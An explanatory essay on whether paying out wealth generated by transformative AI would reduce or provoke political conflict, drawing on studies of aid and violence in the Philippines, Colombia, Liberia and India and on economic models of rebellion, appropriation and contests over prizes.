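# Would distributing AI-generated wealth calm or inflame political conflict?

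## The question and the mixed record of aid in conflict zones

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Economists who study it often expect it to shift income from workers to the owners of the machines. Governments could share the gains by making regular payments to citizens or giving them a stake in the profits. That would make incomes more equal, but it would not necessarily keep the peace.

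Governments and aid agencies have distributed wealth on a smaller scale for decades, often in places already at war. They have paid poor families to keep children in school, given villages grants to spend as they chose, and guaranteed rural households a number of days of paid work. Economists and political scientists have measured the effect on violence. By one estimate, violence fell by about half under a large Indian programme. Elsewhere, armed groups attacked the places that were due to receive the money.

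### Why AI could shrink the wage share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to wages and not to returns on capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain why it could collapse. In their model an economy produces output $Y$ from physical capital $K$, which includes chips and robots, and from instructions $S$ that tell the machines what to do. People can supply the instructions ($H$), and so can AI:

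$$Y = F(K, S), \qquad S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much human work counts, but the outcome depends mainly on $\omega$, which measures how easily AI can replace a person. If $\omega$ is below zero, production needs both AI and people, so scarce human work limits growth however much AI there is, and wages keep their share of income. If $\omega$ is above zero, AI can do the job alone. The labour share then contains the factor $(H/S)^{\omega}$, and because AI multiplies much faster than human brainpower, $H/S$ and the labour share both shrink towards zero. Hardware is then the scarce input, so Growiec and colleagues expect capital's share to approach the whole of income.

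Growiec and colleagues call it highly plausible that workers will become poorer relative to owners. This need not mean lower wages, since workers would be getting a shrinking share of a growing total. They also define transformative AI more strictly than above, as machines that outperform people at every valuable task, so their result describes the most advanced stage of AI development.

Inequality rises because people own capital so unevenly. Each person can do only so much work, but a family can accumulate shares and leave them to its heirs. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Inequality can therefore rise without ownership becoming more concentrated,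 if income shifts from wages, which most people earn, to profits, which few people receive. If foreigners own a country's AI, the profits also leave the country.

### Forms of sharing, forms of conflict

Some proposals hand out cash. Universal basic income (UBI) gives everyone regular cash without conditions. An AI dividend is a regular payment to the public funded by AI profits, taxes on them, or publicly held AI shares. Other proposals spread ownership. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone income-earning assets, while a public wealth fund is a state-held portfolio whose returns go to the public budget or to citizens. Growiec and colleagues judge UBC, or a UBI funded by taxes on capital, most likely to reduce inequality permanently, but their model leaves out politics, including riots and attempts to seize the fund.

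Most of the evidence on violence comes from other types of programs. Conditional cash transfers pay poor households that meet requirements such as keeping children in school. Community-driven development gives grants to villages or districts, where residents choose and run the projects.

Political conflict here means organised struggle over power or policy, from protest and riot to insurgency and civil war. Findings about one form may not apply to another. A payment that changes whether someone risks their livelihood or life by joining a guerrilla band may have no effect on whether they spend an afternoon at a march. Most of the research below counts insurgent attacks or war deaths.

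### Six premises

The case for sharing as a way to keep the peace rests on six premises.

1. AI takes income from many people. If it mostly makes workers more productive, there is little loss to make good.
2. People with less to lose are readier to fight. Economists call what a person gives up by joining a riot, an armed group or a rebellion the opportunity cost of fighting. A steady wage makes it high.
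3. Payments give them more to lose. This is less obvious than it looks, because a cheque that arrives whether or not the recipient joins a rebellion doesn't make joining any dearer.
4. Payments do not create a new prize or target. Armed groups may use force or threats to take a programme's money or goods (predation), or attack the programme to stop it succeeding, whether or not they take anything (sabotage). A group that expects to lose from peace or from a programme's success, and acts to prevent it, is a spoiler.
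5. Recipients accept the source of the money and trust that payment will continue. A bargain can fail because one side cannot make its promise of future behaviour believable, which political scientists call a commitment problem.
6. Money answers the grievance. People may be angry about lost standing, or about horizontal inequality, meaning inequality between ethnic, religious or regional groups as distinct from individuals. An equal payment to everyone leaves the distance between groups where it was.

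If each of the six premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 26 percent of the time. Some failures would also do more harm than others. Payments that give people nothing more to lose do nothing for peace, while payments that create a target make conflict worse. However, payments might calm a country without changing what people have to lose, for instance by making recipients loyal to the government that pays them.

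### How researchers separate cause from coincidence

Simply comparing places that got aid with places that didn't is a poor way to measure aid's effect on violence. Donors and armies often send money where the fighting is worst, so aid and violence occur together even if the aid does nothing. If they instead send it where their staff can work safely, aid appears to reduce violence. Researchers can't observe what would have happened in the same place without the money, so they need to find a believable substitute.

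A randomised trial chooses its comparison group by lot. To test a conditional cash transfer in the Philippines, the World Bank had 130 villages randomly divided into a group that received payments and a group that did not. Because random assignment does not systematically put more peaceful villages in one group, a later difference in violence that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the programme.

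A regression discontinuity study uses a cut-off in a programme's eligibility rules. KALAHI-CIDSS, another Philippine programme, gave community-driven development grants only to municipalities poorer than a set threshold. Researchers compared municipalities just poor enough to qualify with those that narrowly missed out, because the two groups were nearly the same except for the grants. This method provides convincing evidence about municipalities near the threshold but little about those far from it.

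Difference-in-differences compares changes over time in regions with and without payments, though the two groups may differ from the start. Suppose attacks rise from 10 to 14 a year in regions with payments and from 10 to 12 in regions without. The researcher attributes two of the four extra attacks to the general trend and the other two to the programme. A study of Familias en Acción, Colombia's conditional cash transfer, used this method to compare 57 municipalities in the programme with 65 outside it. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the programme. If guerrillas were already advancing on the paid regions for other reasons, the researcher would wrongly attribute the resulting attacks to the payments.

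### Zürcher's count

The most thorough tally is Zürcher's (2020) *The impact of development aid on organised violence*. He screened more than 11,000 titles, read about 200 studies in full and kept 32. He excluded most of the rest because they had no way to isolate the effect of aid. The 32 studies cover 36 interventions, which he reduced to 34 cases by merging studies that updated earlier ones. The studies found that aid increased violence in 14 cases, reduced it in seven, had no effect in eight, and either increased or reduced it depending on context in five. Zürcher concluded that aid in conflict regions is more likely to raise violence than to lower it.

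His case-by-case list makes it possible to see where that result comes from.

| Type of aid | More violence | No effect | Less violence | Varied with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects run by US military commanders | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Community-driven development | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Public works and job training | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional cash transfers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Humanitarian and food aid | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
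| Large infrastructure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Several types together | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(The columns add up to 13 and 9 where his summary has 14 and 8, a discrepancy of one case that changes nothing important.)

All five cases of humanitarian and food aid showed more violence. Without them, the record is close to even, with eight cases of more violence and seven of less. Food and medicine are easy to steal and sell in a war zone, so they are a doubtful model for a bank transfer. One of the five, a study of American food aid to 125 countries, also found that the aid lengthened civil wars but did not start any, and a country at peace has more reason to care about whether wars start than how long they last. Cash and jobs are the most similar to an AI dividend, and they account for two cases of more violence, three of less and two of no effect. Three of those seven cases are studies of the same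 Indian job guarantee, so there is far too little evidence for a general conclusion about whether payments to households increase or reduce violence.

The sample is also geographically skewed. Twenty-one of the 36 interventions were in Iraq or Afghanistan, which Zürcher suspects is largely because the American and allied armies there kept detailed records of both spending and attacks. Foreign troops in those countries were handing out grants while fighting a war, which makes it hard to generalise from the results.

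Zürcher concluded from the studies he read that aid is most likely to calm a district when several conditions hold together. A respected authority distributes the aid fairly and openly. The project is small, low-tech, valued by local people and open to their participation, and ideally it improves livelihoods and creates jobs. The community that benefits is united, without rival factions. The insurgents have local roots, fight mainly over grievances, and are too weak to sabotage the project. Zürcher writes that these requirements are "hardly ever met in conflict affected countries".

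He inferred most of this list, since the studies almost never tested such conditions directly. The best-supported condition is that the insurgents are weak. Five studies suggest that aid lowers violence only where the area was already fairly secure, so government payments made before any fighting starts look more promising than aid meant to pacify a contested area. Andrew Beath and colleagues, who studied a randomised programme of village grants in Afghanistan, argued that development programmes are better at stopping violence from spreading than at reducing it where it has taken hold.

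### Why a count is not an average

Zürcher's tally counts each case once, whatever the size of its effect, so India's job guarantee and the Philippine village grants carry equal weight. The job guarantee reached nearly 50 million households, and Aditya Dasgupta and colleagues estimated that it cut violent incidents and deaths by roughly 50 percent. The village grants raised casualties by fewer than three deaths in a municipality of around 30,000 people.

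Small studies cause a different problem. Suppose three of them each find a 10 percent fall in attacks, but none is precise enough to rule out luck. A tally of results would list all three as "no effect", while an average weighted by precision might show a 10 percent fall too clear to put down to luck. But the studies in this literature can't be averaged this way because they don't share a common measure. Some researchers counted attacks or deaths, while others measured how long a war lasted or how safe villagers felt. The tally lists job-training programmes in Liberia and in Helmand, Afghanistan, as "no effect" based on what participants told interviewers about their attitudes to violence.

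Classifying the results also takes judgement. Radha Iyengar and colleagues studied labour-intensive projects that American commanders funded in Iraq, and found fewer attacks on civilians but more on soldiers. Zürcher classified this as an increase in violence, while J-PAL's *Governance, Crime, and Conflict Initiative Evidence Wrap-up* (2026) lists the same study under aid that reduces conflict. One of the papers on India's job guarantee counts as a case of more violence, although the increase came mainly from police attacks on Maoist rebels, possibly because villagers had begun to inform on the rebels. A government might consider that a success. Dasgupta and colleagues attributed their opposite result to better data, which came from local-language newspapers instead of the English-language press.

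Even a real fall in attacks can be a misleading sign of progress. Insurgents may stop attacking so that aid projects keep arriving for them to tax, which makes them richer while the district is quiet. Zürcher calls this aid gate-keeping. None of the 32 studies tested for it.

### Other readings of the same evidence

J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, wrote its review with a sister organisation, Innovations for Poverty Action, for the British foreign ministry. The review groups studies of aid by whether they found less violence, mixed results or more violence, and notes that few randomised evaluations exist. It cites with approval the conclusions of Zürcher's 2020 review and of his earlier review of 19 studies, *What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence* (2017). Zürcher's 2020 review updates the 2017 one, so the two count as a single piece of support.

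Zürcher and J-PAL disagree about whether the type of aid matters. Zürcher found no type that reliably lowers violence and attributed the differences to context. J-PAL thinks type does matter, and its strongest evidence is the two Philippine programmes, which were run by the same government agency. The village grants brought more insurgent attacks, while the cash transfers brought fewer incidents in their first nine months, perhaps because electronic payments straight to households are harder to disrupt. But that benefit had faded by the second year, the Colombian cash transfer was associated with more killings by guerrillas, and a randomised trial of cash payments in Niger found more conflict while the programme was running. Paying households directly may help, but it clearly isn't enough to reliably lower violence.

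The economist Edward Miguel gives a more favourable reading in *Spillovers and General Equilibrium Effects of Social Protection Programs*, published in a handbook on social protection (transfers, pensions and public works). He writes in the introduction that cash transfers can "reduce the risk of armed conflict", but his support for this is thin, since it rests on the Philippine trial alone. A large Kenyan cash experiment he also discusses found no meaningful change in crime, and he cites the food-aid study as evidence to the contrary. He also describes encouraging evidence that India's job guarantee weakened the link between bad monsoons and Maoist violence, though that programme provides paid work, not cash transfers. He does not discuss the Colombian and Nigerien results. His conclusion claims only that conflict fell "in some but not all instances", which the evidence supports better.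 Miguel also warns that journals may publish striking estimates and leave null results unpublished.

Elsewhere in the handbook, Guarin and Londoño-Vélez (2025) report in *Conflict, Social Protection, and Reparations* that social protection can lower the risk of conflict by easing grievances and making it less worthwhile to take up arms, but that expanding it can also increase violence in the short to medium run. They say the evidence is sparse because war makes it hard to find people, survey them and follow them over time. A tally that ignores timing will count a brief spike in violence during a programme's roll-out and a lasting escalation as the same result.

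The World Bank's *The Impact of Social Safety Nets on Economic, Social, and Political Outcomes* (2025) covers cash, goods, public works and similar support in fragile and violent places. Use of this support is growing, but the paper's summary describes its impacts there as "still not fully understood". The web page of the World Bank's *Sahel Adaptive Social Protection Program*, updated in February 2026, is more positive and credits such programmes with "strong impacts" even amid conflict. Its evidence includes interviews in Burkina Faso and Cameroon, where refugees described regaining some material stability. That is a good reason to run a safety net, but it doesn't show that attacks fell.

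### From poor war zones to rich states

Nearly all of these studies concern poor places, many of them at war, while much of the debate about AI wealth concerns rich states with working tax offices, strong police forces and no insurgents. Some of Zürcher's conditions are easier to meet in rich states, since an armed group that holds no territory will struggle to stop a bank transfer. Others are no easier to meet, because a rich country can be bitterly divided, and many of its citizens may not regard the government, or the AI companies the money comes from, as a respected authority.

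The recipients would differ too. Aid to poor families in the Philippines added to what they already had, whereas an AI dividend would go partly to people who had just lost a salary and would compare the payment with it. The conflict to worry about would also more likely be protests, strikes and riots, which hardly appear in data on insurgent attacks.

The political effects of very large programmes are hard to measure. Randomised trials, cut-offs and before-and-after comparisons all compare places that received money with places that didn't. If a programme changes the politics of a whole country, both groups change together and the comparison misses the effect. Miguel points out that researchers may miss the largest effects for this reason. The Kenyan experiment was unusually large for the field, with transfers worth about 16 percent of the local economy in the peak year, but it still relied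 on a comparison with villages that got nothing, and a national AI dividend would leave no such villages.

An AI dividend would also take money from some of the richest and best-connected owners in the country. Foreign donors financed almost every programme in Zürcher's count, with India's job guarantee the main exception, so the people living around a project seldom had to give anything up. The aid studies therefore offer almost no evidence of how the owners would respond to a dividend.

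## Whether income makes people less willing to fight

Simple arithmetic can show when a payment gives people more to lose by taking up arms.

### The arithmetic of joining a rebellion

Take a labourer who is deciding whether to join an armed group. Staying out pays a wage $w$. Joining means giving up the wage for a chance $p$ of winning loot worth $V$, and getting nothing if the group loses. Suppose the labourer cares only about the average amount of money each choice brings. In economists' terms, utility (how good an outcome is for the person) is then linear in money, and the labourer fights when

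$$pV > w$$

People are less willing to fight when wages are higher and more willing when there is more to loot. The idea comes from Gary Becker's 1968 work on the economics of crime.

Now suppose the government pays everyone, including fighters, an amount $T$. Staying out is then worth $w + T$ and fighting is worth $pV + T$. Because the payment adds the same amount to both options, the labourer makes the same choice as before, whatever its size.

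Most people dislike risk more than this. An extra 10 matters a great deal to someone with nothing and much less to someone with 100, and a simple way to represent this is to treat utility as the square root of income. If the wage is 10, the loot is 100 and the chance of winning is 0.3, fighting brings in 30 on average. That is three times the wage, so someone who cared only about averages would fight. The cautious labourer stays home, because the wage has a utility of $\sqrt{10} = 3.16$, while fighting carries a 70 percent chance of ending up with nothing and has a utility of $0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3.0$.

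A payment of 20 that everyone keeps reverses the choice. Staying out is now worth $\sqrt{30} = 5.48$, while fighting is worth

$$0.3\sqrt{120} + 0.7\sqrt{20} = 6.42$$

Both options have improved, but fighting has improved more because the government has in effect insured the labourer against losing. Money does the most good to someone who would otherwise have nothing, who in this example is the defeated rebel.

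| | Staying out | Fighting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 3.16 | 3.00 | Stays out |
| Payment of 20, kept in every case | 5.48 | 6.42 | Fights |
| Payment of 20, lost by anyone who fights | 5.48 | 3.00 | Stays out |
| Payment of 20, kept, but fighting carries a 0.3 chance of death | 5.48 | 5.08 | Stays out |

If fighters forfeit the payment, fighting is worth no more than it was at the start, and staying out is worth much more. With these numbers, even a 28 percent chance of losing the payment is enough to keep the labourer at home.

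The last row assumes that out of ten fighters, three win, four lose and survive, and three die, with death counting as zero. The dead can't collect the payment, so the risk of death works as a partial forfeiture. A larger payment discourages fighting only to the extent that fighting puts the money at risk, so the size of the payment does matter here. With the same risk of death, a labourer who received a payment of 5 would still fight, because fighting would be worth 3.97 and staying out 3.87, while one who received 20 would not.

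The example deliberately uses a labourer who is nearly indifferent between fighting and staying out. At a wage of 30, staying out is the better choice with or without the payment. If someone's taste for risk did not change with income, a payment they kept whether or not they fought would not affect their choice, as in the linear case.

The model also leaves out a good deal. Its loot is a fixed sum, although a payment fund that rebels could capture would add to it. Economists study that effect with what they call contest models. In this model, nobody fights out of conviction, for revenge or because a commander forces them to. The labourer decides alone, although rebellion is usually safer in a crowd. A job is worth only its wage, excluding any status or purpose that people may get from work. The wage also stays at 10 whatever happens to the loot, which is a serious gap because the same economic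 shock often changes both.

### When wages and loot move together

An oil boom makes a country richer and might raise wages, but it also makes the oil revenue more tempting to steal. In *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008) worked out which effect is stronger by adding theft to a standard model of international trade.

The model economy is a small country that sells its goods at world prices. One of its two industries relies heavily on capital and the other on labour. Some people work in neither and live by taking what others produce. Dal Bó and Dal Bó call this appropriation, a term that covers everyone from car-stereo thieves to a guerrilla army that taxes a territory. It requires people but no capital. Each person who joins increases the total taken but reduces what each of the others gets, and people keep switching between working and taking until one pays as well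 as the other.

Let $L$ be the number of workers, $L_A$ the number who live by appropriation, and $A(L_A)$ the fraction of output they take. With a wage $w$, a stock of capital $K$ and a return $r$ on each unit of it, their equilibrium condition rearranges to

$$A(L_A) = \frac{wL}{rK + wL} \times \frac{L_A}{L}$$

The first term on the right is what the labour share would be if everyone had a job. When it falls, a worker who leaves a job to fight gives up less relative to what there is to take, so more people switch from working to fighting.

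If the world price of the capital-intensive good rises, that industry expands and the labour-intensive one contracts. The expanding industry needs few workers for each machine, so at the old wage it can't absorb everyone the other industry lets go. Wages fall, the return on capital rises and appropriation grows. A higher price for the labour-intensive good has the opposite effect. So growth can reduce or increase conflict, depending on which industry it comes from.

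In one of their illustrative economies, with 100 workers and 100 units of capital, a 4 percent rise in the price of the capital-intensive good can increase the number of appropriators from 30 to 40. Wages fall by about 4 percent and the return on capital rises by about 8 percent. The levels are unrealistic, since no real country has a third of its workforce in banditry, but a modest change in prices can clearly move many people from work into banditry.

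Better technology in the capital-intensive industry has the same effect as a higher price. This holds even if the technology raises the productivity of workers and machines equally, so the result does not depend on machines replacing workers. In another example, a 5 percent productivity gain in that industry raises national output, but larger gains lower it because so many people leave production to live off everyone else. Even the owners of capital can end up poorer than they were before the technology improved.

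Dal Bó and Dal Bó conclude that equal lump-sum payments do not reduce conflict, for the same reason that $T$ cancelled above. A wage subsidy funded by a tax on capital does reduce it, because people collect the subsidy only by working. They also give a case where a 10 percent wage subsidy leaves the owners of capital better off despite the tax, because less is stolen from them. Economists usually regard such a subsidy as less efficient than cash because it distorts people's choices, but here the aim is to change whether people work or loot.

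### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Checking whether countries with oil have more wars is not enough to test this, because the two could be correlated even if oil did not cause war. In the model, conflict draws workers out of production and leaves the economy more dependent on its capital-intensive industry, such as oil. Dube and Vargas (2013) avoided this problem in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* by using world commodity prices, which Colombia's guerrillas do not control.

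Colombia exports coffee, which takes many workers to produce, and oil, which takes few. Dube and Vargas followed more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, during a war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. They checked whether, when the price of either commodity changed, violence changed more in the municipalities that produced more of it.

The price of coffee fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. "Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict" estimates that in Colombia the slump led to 18 percent more guerrilla attacks, 31 percent more paramilitary attacks and 14 percent more war deaths in coffee municipalities, relative to places that grew none. Wages and working hours also fell most in coffee areas, as expected if people were joining armed groups because they had less to give up.

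Oil showed the opposite pattern. Its price rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by 14 percent more in oil municipalities than elsewhere. Royalties increased municipal budgets there, and kidnappings of politicians and local leaders also rose, which suggests that armed groups were after public money. Dube and Vargas call this the rapacity effect. Coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil, while sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, so the difference is unlikely to be specific to oil and coffee.

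They also tested rival explanations. Ruined coffee growers might have switched to coca, a trade that is itself violent, but satellite data showed no increase in coca planting in coffee areas. Local governments might have invited paramilitaries in to guard the oil. If so, violence should have risen more where the paramilitaries' political allies controlled the council, but it did not.

This is good evidence that both halves of the theory operate in a real war. It is weaker evidence about how wars begin, because Colombia's started in the 1960s. Economists who compare whole countries still disagree about whether falling export prices cause new civil wars. The coffee result is also about wages, which pickers lose if they leave work to join the guerrillas. A government cheque may not deter people from joining in the same way, because they don't have to turn up for work to receive it.

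### Two experiments in Liberia

Liberia emerged in 2003 from 15 years of civil war and instability, with many former fighters and few jobs. *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) studies ex-fighters there who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A programme offered some of the men farm training, counselling and supplies to start farming. Fourteen months after it ended, those who had accepted were farming more, earning more from it and spending fewer hours on illicit work. They also showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war.

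Some of the men never got their supplies and were expecting a cash payment later instead. These men cut back the most on illicit and mercenary activity. They may have been holding back to avoid missing the payment, since a man who had gone abroad to fight could hardly count on being there to collect it. The income they had already received does not easily explain the change, because they had received less than the others.

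The trial randomized who got the offer but not who had to wait, so this comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial. Waiting also restrains people only while they believe the money is coming, and a donor can suddenly end that belief, as the United States did when it shut down USAID, its aid agency. Still, the men's working hours and their interest in a war next door test the opportunity-cost theory more directly than the attitudes Zürcher relied on to conclude that there was no effect.

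A second experiment tested giving men money unconditionally. In *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) went back to 999 men whom Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan had recruited a decade earlier in Monrovia, Liberia. The men, then aged 25 on average, included pickpockets, drug dealers and robbers, and about a third had fought in the country's civil wars. The government and the United Nations mission worried that such men would also take part in riots and election violence or join mercenary bands, but the study measured crime and aggression, not political conflict.

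Half of the men, chosen by public draw, got eight weeks of group therapy. Facilitators, most of them former fighters or criminals, taught them to manage anger, plan ahead and see themselves as ordinary members of society. A surprise second draw decided who got $200 in cash, roughly three months' earnings, with no conditions. The men therefore got therapy, cash, both or neither. The table shows the change in an index of antisocial behaviour, compared with the men who got neither, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the men typically differ from one another).

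| | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy only | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

All three cash-only figures are small enough to be due to chance. The first is the most interesting for the theory because, a month after the grant, the men with cash were much better off economically, by about 0.6 standard deviations, but behaved hardly any differently. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement in behaviour. Within a year the economic gain had disappeared, because most of the small businesses the men had started were lost to theft, seizure by the authorities, illness or bad weather.

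The effects of therapy with cash did last. Ten years on, men who had received both reported about half as many thefts and robberies as the comparison group, and nearly all of the improvement came from the quarter of men with the worst records at the start. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the cash gave the men time to practise a new way of life, since they could pay for food and decent clothes for a few months without going back to stealing. That explanation remains a guess, because after ten years the results of therapy with cash and therapy alone are too close to tell apart.

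These results all rely on the men's own reports, and men who had been through therapy might have been more eager to look reformed. To check, local researchers spent several days with each of 240 men after the one-year survey. They found that some men underreported things like theft and drug use, but found no sign that the treated men did this more.

A single $200 grant is a poor stand-in for an AI dividend paid monthly for life. Still, its results are fairly direct evidence against the idea that money alone makes young men behave better.

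### India's job guarantee

Unlike a cash payment, paid work takes up the day. Since 2006 India has promised every rural household 100 days of manual work a year at the minimum wage, at a cost of around 1 percent of national income. Someone living in the forest with a guerrilla unit can't turn up at the worksite, so they forfeit the wage.

The guarantee should also help in bad years. In the worked example, the labourer stays out of the rebellion as long as the wage is above 9. If a drought cuts the wage to 5, fighting becomes the better choice, worth 3.0 to the labourer against 2.24 for working. A guaranteed job at the old wage of 10 would keep the labourer out of the rebellion, though nobody would need it in a normal year.

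The rebels in this case are India's Maoists, who have been fighting the state since 1967 and had about 15,000 members in 2006. The government hoped the programme would weaken them. It started in the poorest districts and reached the whole countryside by April 2008. *Guns and butter?*, by Khanna and Zimmermann, compares districts on either side of the poverty cut-off for joining early. Over the following year, the programme led to about 914 more deaths in about 368 more incidents, with most of the increase in the first few months.

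The increase in violence that at first seems to contradict the theory came largely from police attacks on the rebels, as mentioned earlier. Khanna and Zimmermann suspect that villagers were informing on the Maoists. If so, they did it because they expected to benefit from the programme. There is some evidence that the Maoists also attacked more civilians, perhaps in revenge. A fight over the money that the districts were due to receive could also explain part of the violence.

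The opportunity cost of fighting had probably not risen much by then. At first there was not enough work for everyone who wanted it, and corrupt officials underpaid people or claimed wages for workers who did not exist. Rural households had gained mostly a promise of income, but they seem to have acted on it anyway, which fits the behaviour of the Liberian men who were waiting for their cash.

Two other studies had more encouraging results. Dasgupta and colleagues found a large fall in violence, though Khanna and Zimmermann note that this was a long-run effect concentrated in Andhra Pradesh, which ran the programme unusually well. Thiemo Fetzer found a weaker link between poor rains and Maoist violence under the programme. We would expect both results if paid work, where it was really available, kept people from joining the rebels.

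The studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because one covers the first year and the others a longer period. Violence could have risen at first with a burst of police raids and then fallen. The difference in method probably doesn't explain the conflicting results. Khanna and Zimmermann (2014), in *Fighting Maoist violence*, compared changes over time instead of using the poverty cut-off, and again found more violence in the short run. The comparison around the cut-off can't show what happened later, because by then the districts just above it had the programme too.

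A fall in violence under a jobs programme has more than one possible explanation. A state that runs such a programme well may also have better police. Poor rains might also lead to violence in ways other than making hungry people easier to recruit. Oliver Vanden Eynde, whose work Khanna and Zimmermann discuss, found that Maoists attack more civilians after bad rains, possibly to scare poor villagers out of selling information to the police. If so, the job guarantee might have reduced these attacks by making villagers less desperate to sell. Zürcher lists both employment and information as ways that aid can reduce violence, and in India their effects are very hard to separate.

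The short-run deaths matter whichever explanation is right. In *The Elusive Peace Dividend of Development Policy*, a review of research on conflict and development, Rohner and Thoenig (2021) warn that anti-poverty policies can "spectacularly backfire" when governments ignore how armed groups and their opponents will react. They recommend pairing economic help with political reforms.

### AI as a shock to wages and loot

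In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's terms, transformative AI is enormous progress in capital-intensive production. Growiec and colleagues expect the labour share, the first term on the right of the equation above, to approach zero once AI can do people's jobs. As it shrinks, honest work pays less relative to what there is to take, even if wages don't fall. If every wage doubled while profits rose tenfold, more people in the model would still live by appropriation than before.

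An equal dividend would not help in that model because it cancels out. A wage subsidy would help, but only while employers still want workers. It does nothing for people nobody will hire, and there could be a lot of them as AI improves.

That leaves payments that people can lose. A monthly dividend works better for this than a single large grant, because there is always another instalment to lose. Shares that people own outright are more like the $200 in Monrovia, since a rebel would keep them unless the state confiscated them. A government could stop the dividend of anyone convicted of political violence, but it could just as easily cut off strikers and peaceful protesters. A basic income with such a clause would no longer be unconditional, and it might prevent unrest mainly by frightening people.

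The analogy fits some countries better than others. In a country that keeps its AI profits, the two Colombian shocks could arrive together. Wages would fall, as they did in the coffee districts, while the wealth worth fighting over would grow, as it did around the oil wells. If a country rents its AI from foreign firms, much of the profit would go abroad, so its experience might be closer to the coffee slump alone. The importing country also fits the model better, because the model assumes an economy too small to affect world prices. Neither country fits the model's assumption that everyone who wants a job can find one.

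AI wealth is also harder to steal than oil revenue. Colombian armed groups could get oil royalties by kidnapping the mayor of a town that had just received them. An AI company's profits are held in bank accounts and reflected in its share price, and an armed group that seized a data centre would have trouble selling its contents. To take that wealth, a group would mostly need to control the state that taxes it, and a coup or an election may require far fewer idle young men than a guerrilla war.

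Dal Bó and Dal Bó's results also require conflict to be more labour-intensive than the economy as a whole. AI makes this condition easier to meet at first, as the rest of the economy sheds workers. But if drones and software take over the fighting and guarding, the number of people with no better alternative to fighting will matter much less.

A large dividend might calm people more than the equation implies, because comfortable people have a lot to lose by dying. Dal Bó and Dal Bó left deaths out of their model and maintain that adding them would not change the results. But adding them did change the worked example, where a payment of 20 and a serious risk of death together kept the labourer at home. This is some reason to prefer a generous dividend to a token one.

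The biggest weakness of the analogy may be that armed groups were already recruiting in most of these places. A Colombian coffee picker who lost work in 1999 could join the guerrillas or the paramilitaries, who had tens of thousands of fighters between them. Most office workers who lose their jobs to AI will have no such organisation nearby, and they may be angrier about losing status than about losing income. None of these studies measured how a new armed movement starts.

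## When the money becomes something to fight over

In the worked example, the labourer was fighting for a fixed amount of loot, but a large payment programme can add to that amount. People can prey on such a programme in several ways, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

The simplest way to capture aid is to steal it. *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (Nunn and Qian, 2014) collects accounts of theft, including reports that looters in Somalia took between 20 and 80 percent of food shipments in the early 1990s and that stolen food was later traded for arms in Ethiopia. Armed groups can also tax a programme by charging for safe passage or taking a cut from recipients. Aid organisations in the Afghan province of Uruzgan gave the Taliban more than a third of their food and farm aid. Officials can divert aid without violence, and in Rwanda in the early 1990s they stole so much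 food that donors cancelled several shipments. Rivals may also fight for control of the institution that makes the payments, because whoever runs it decides who gets the money.

### Why rivals waste part of a prize

Economists study such struggles with contest models, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas survey in *Economics of Conflict*. In the standard version, two equally strong rivals want a prize worth $V$. They spend $x_1$ and $x_2$ on soldiers, lawyers or whatever else helps them win, and neither gets the spending back. The first rival's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, so on average it gains

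$$\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}V - x_1$$

It keeps spending more until the last unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings:

$$\frac{x_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2}V = 1$$

The rivals are equal, so they spend the same amount $x$. The condition becomes $V/4x = 1$, which gives $x = V/4$. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and each still has an even chance of winning, as if neither had spent anything. The waste grows with the number of rivals, and by the same calculation ten equal rivals would waste 90 percent of the prize.

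Suppose two rivals are fighting over a prize worth 100. Each spends 25, so 50 goes to waste. If the government first irreversibly assigns 80 to individual citizens, only 20 is left to fight over. Each rival then spends 5, and the waste falls to 10. This is a good argument for sharing wealth widely, and it doesn't depend on recipients being grateful or having more to lose.

The reduction in waste depends on the assignment being secure. If the winner can take back half of what the citizens received, the rivals are competing for 60 and will waste 30. If the winner can take back all of it, the waste returns to 50 and the assignment has achieved nothing. This is a realistic worry because the 20 left over might include control of the government, which can usually change the law that assigned the other 80.

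The exact figure of one half shouldn't be taken too seriously, because a rival's chances may depend on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio, as Hirshleifer explains in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. His formula is an S-shaped curve that is steepest where the rivals are equal. Suppose that at this point one more unit of spending adds 2.5 percentage points to a rival's chance of winning. With a prize of 100, the extra unit brings in 2.5 on average, so it is worth spending. Under this formula, securing 80 of the 100 would prevent the contest entirely, because an extra unit spent on the remaining 20 would bring in only 0.5.

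Rivals may also settle, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss several reasons to do so, including the destruction and uncertainty of open conflict. But the terms of a settlement are likely to reflect how each side would do in a fight, so both have reason to arm even if they never use their weapons. The waste in the model therefore measures lost resources rather than deaths.

### Coltan, gold and what people can hide

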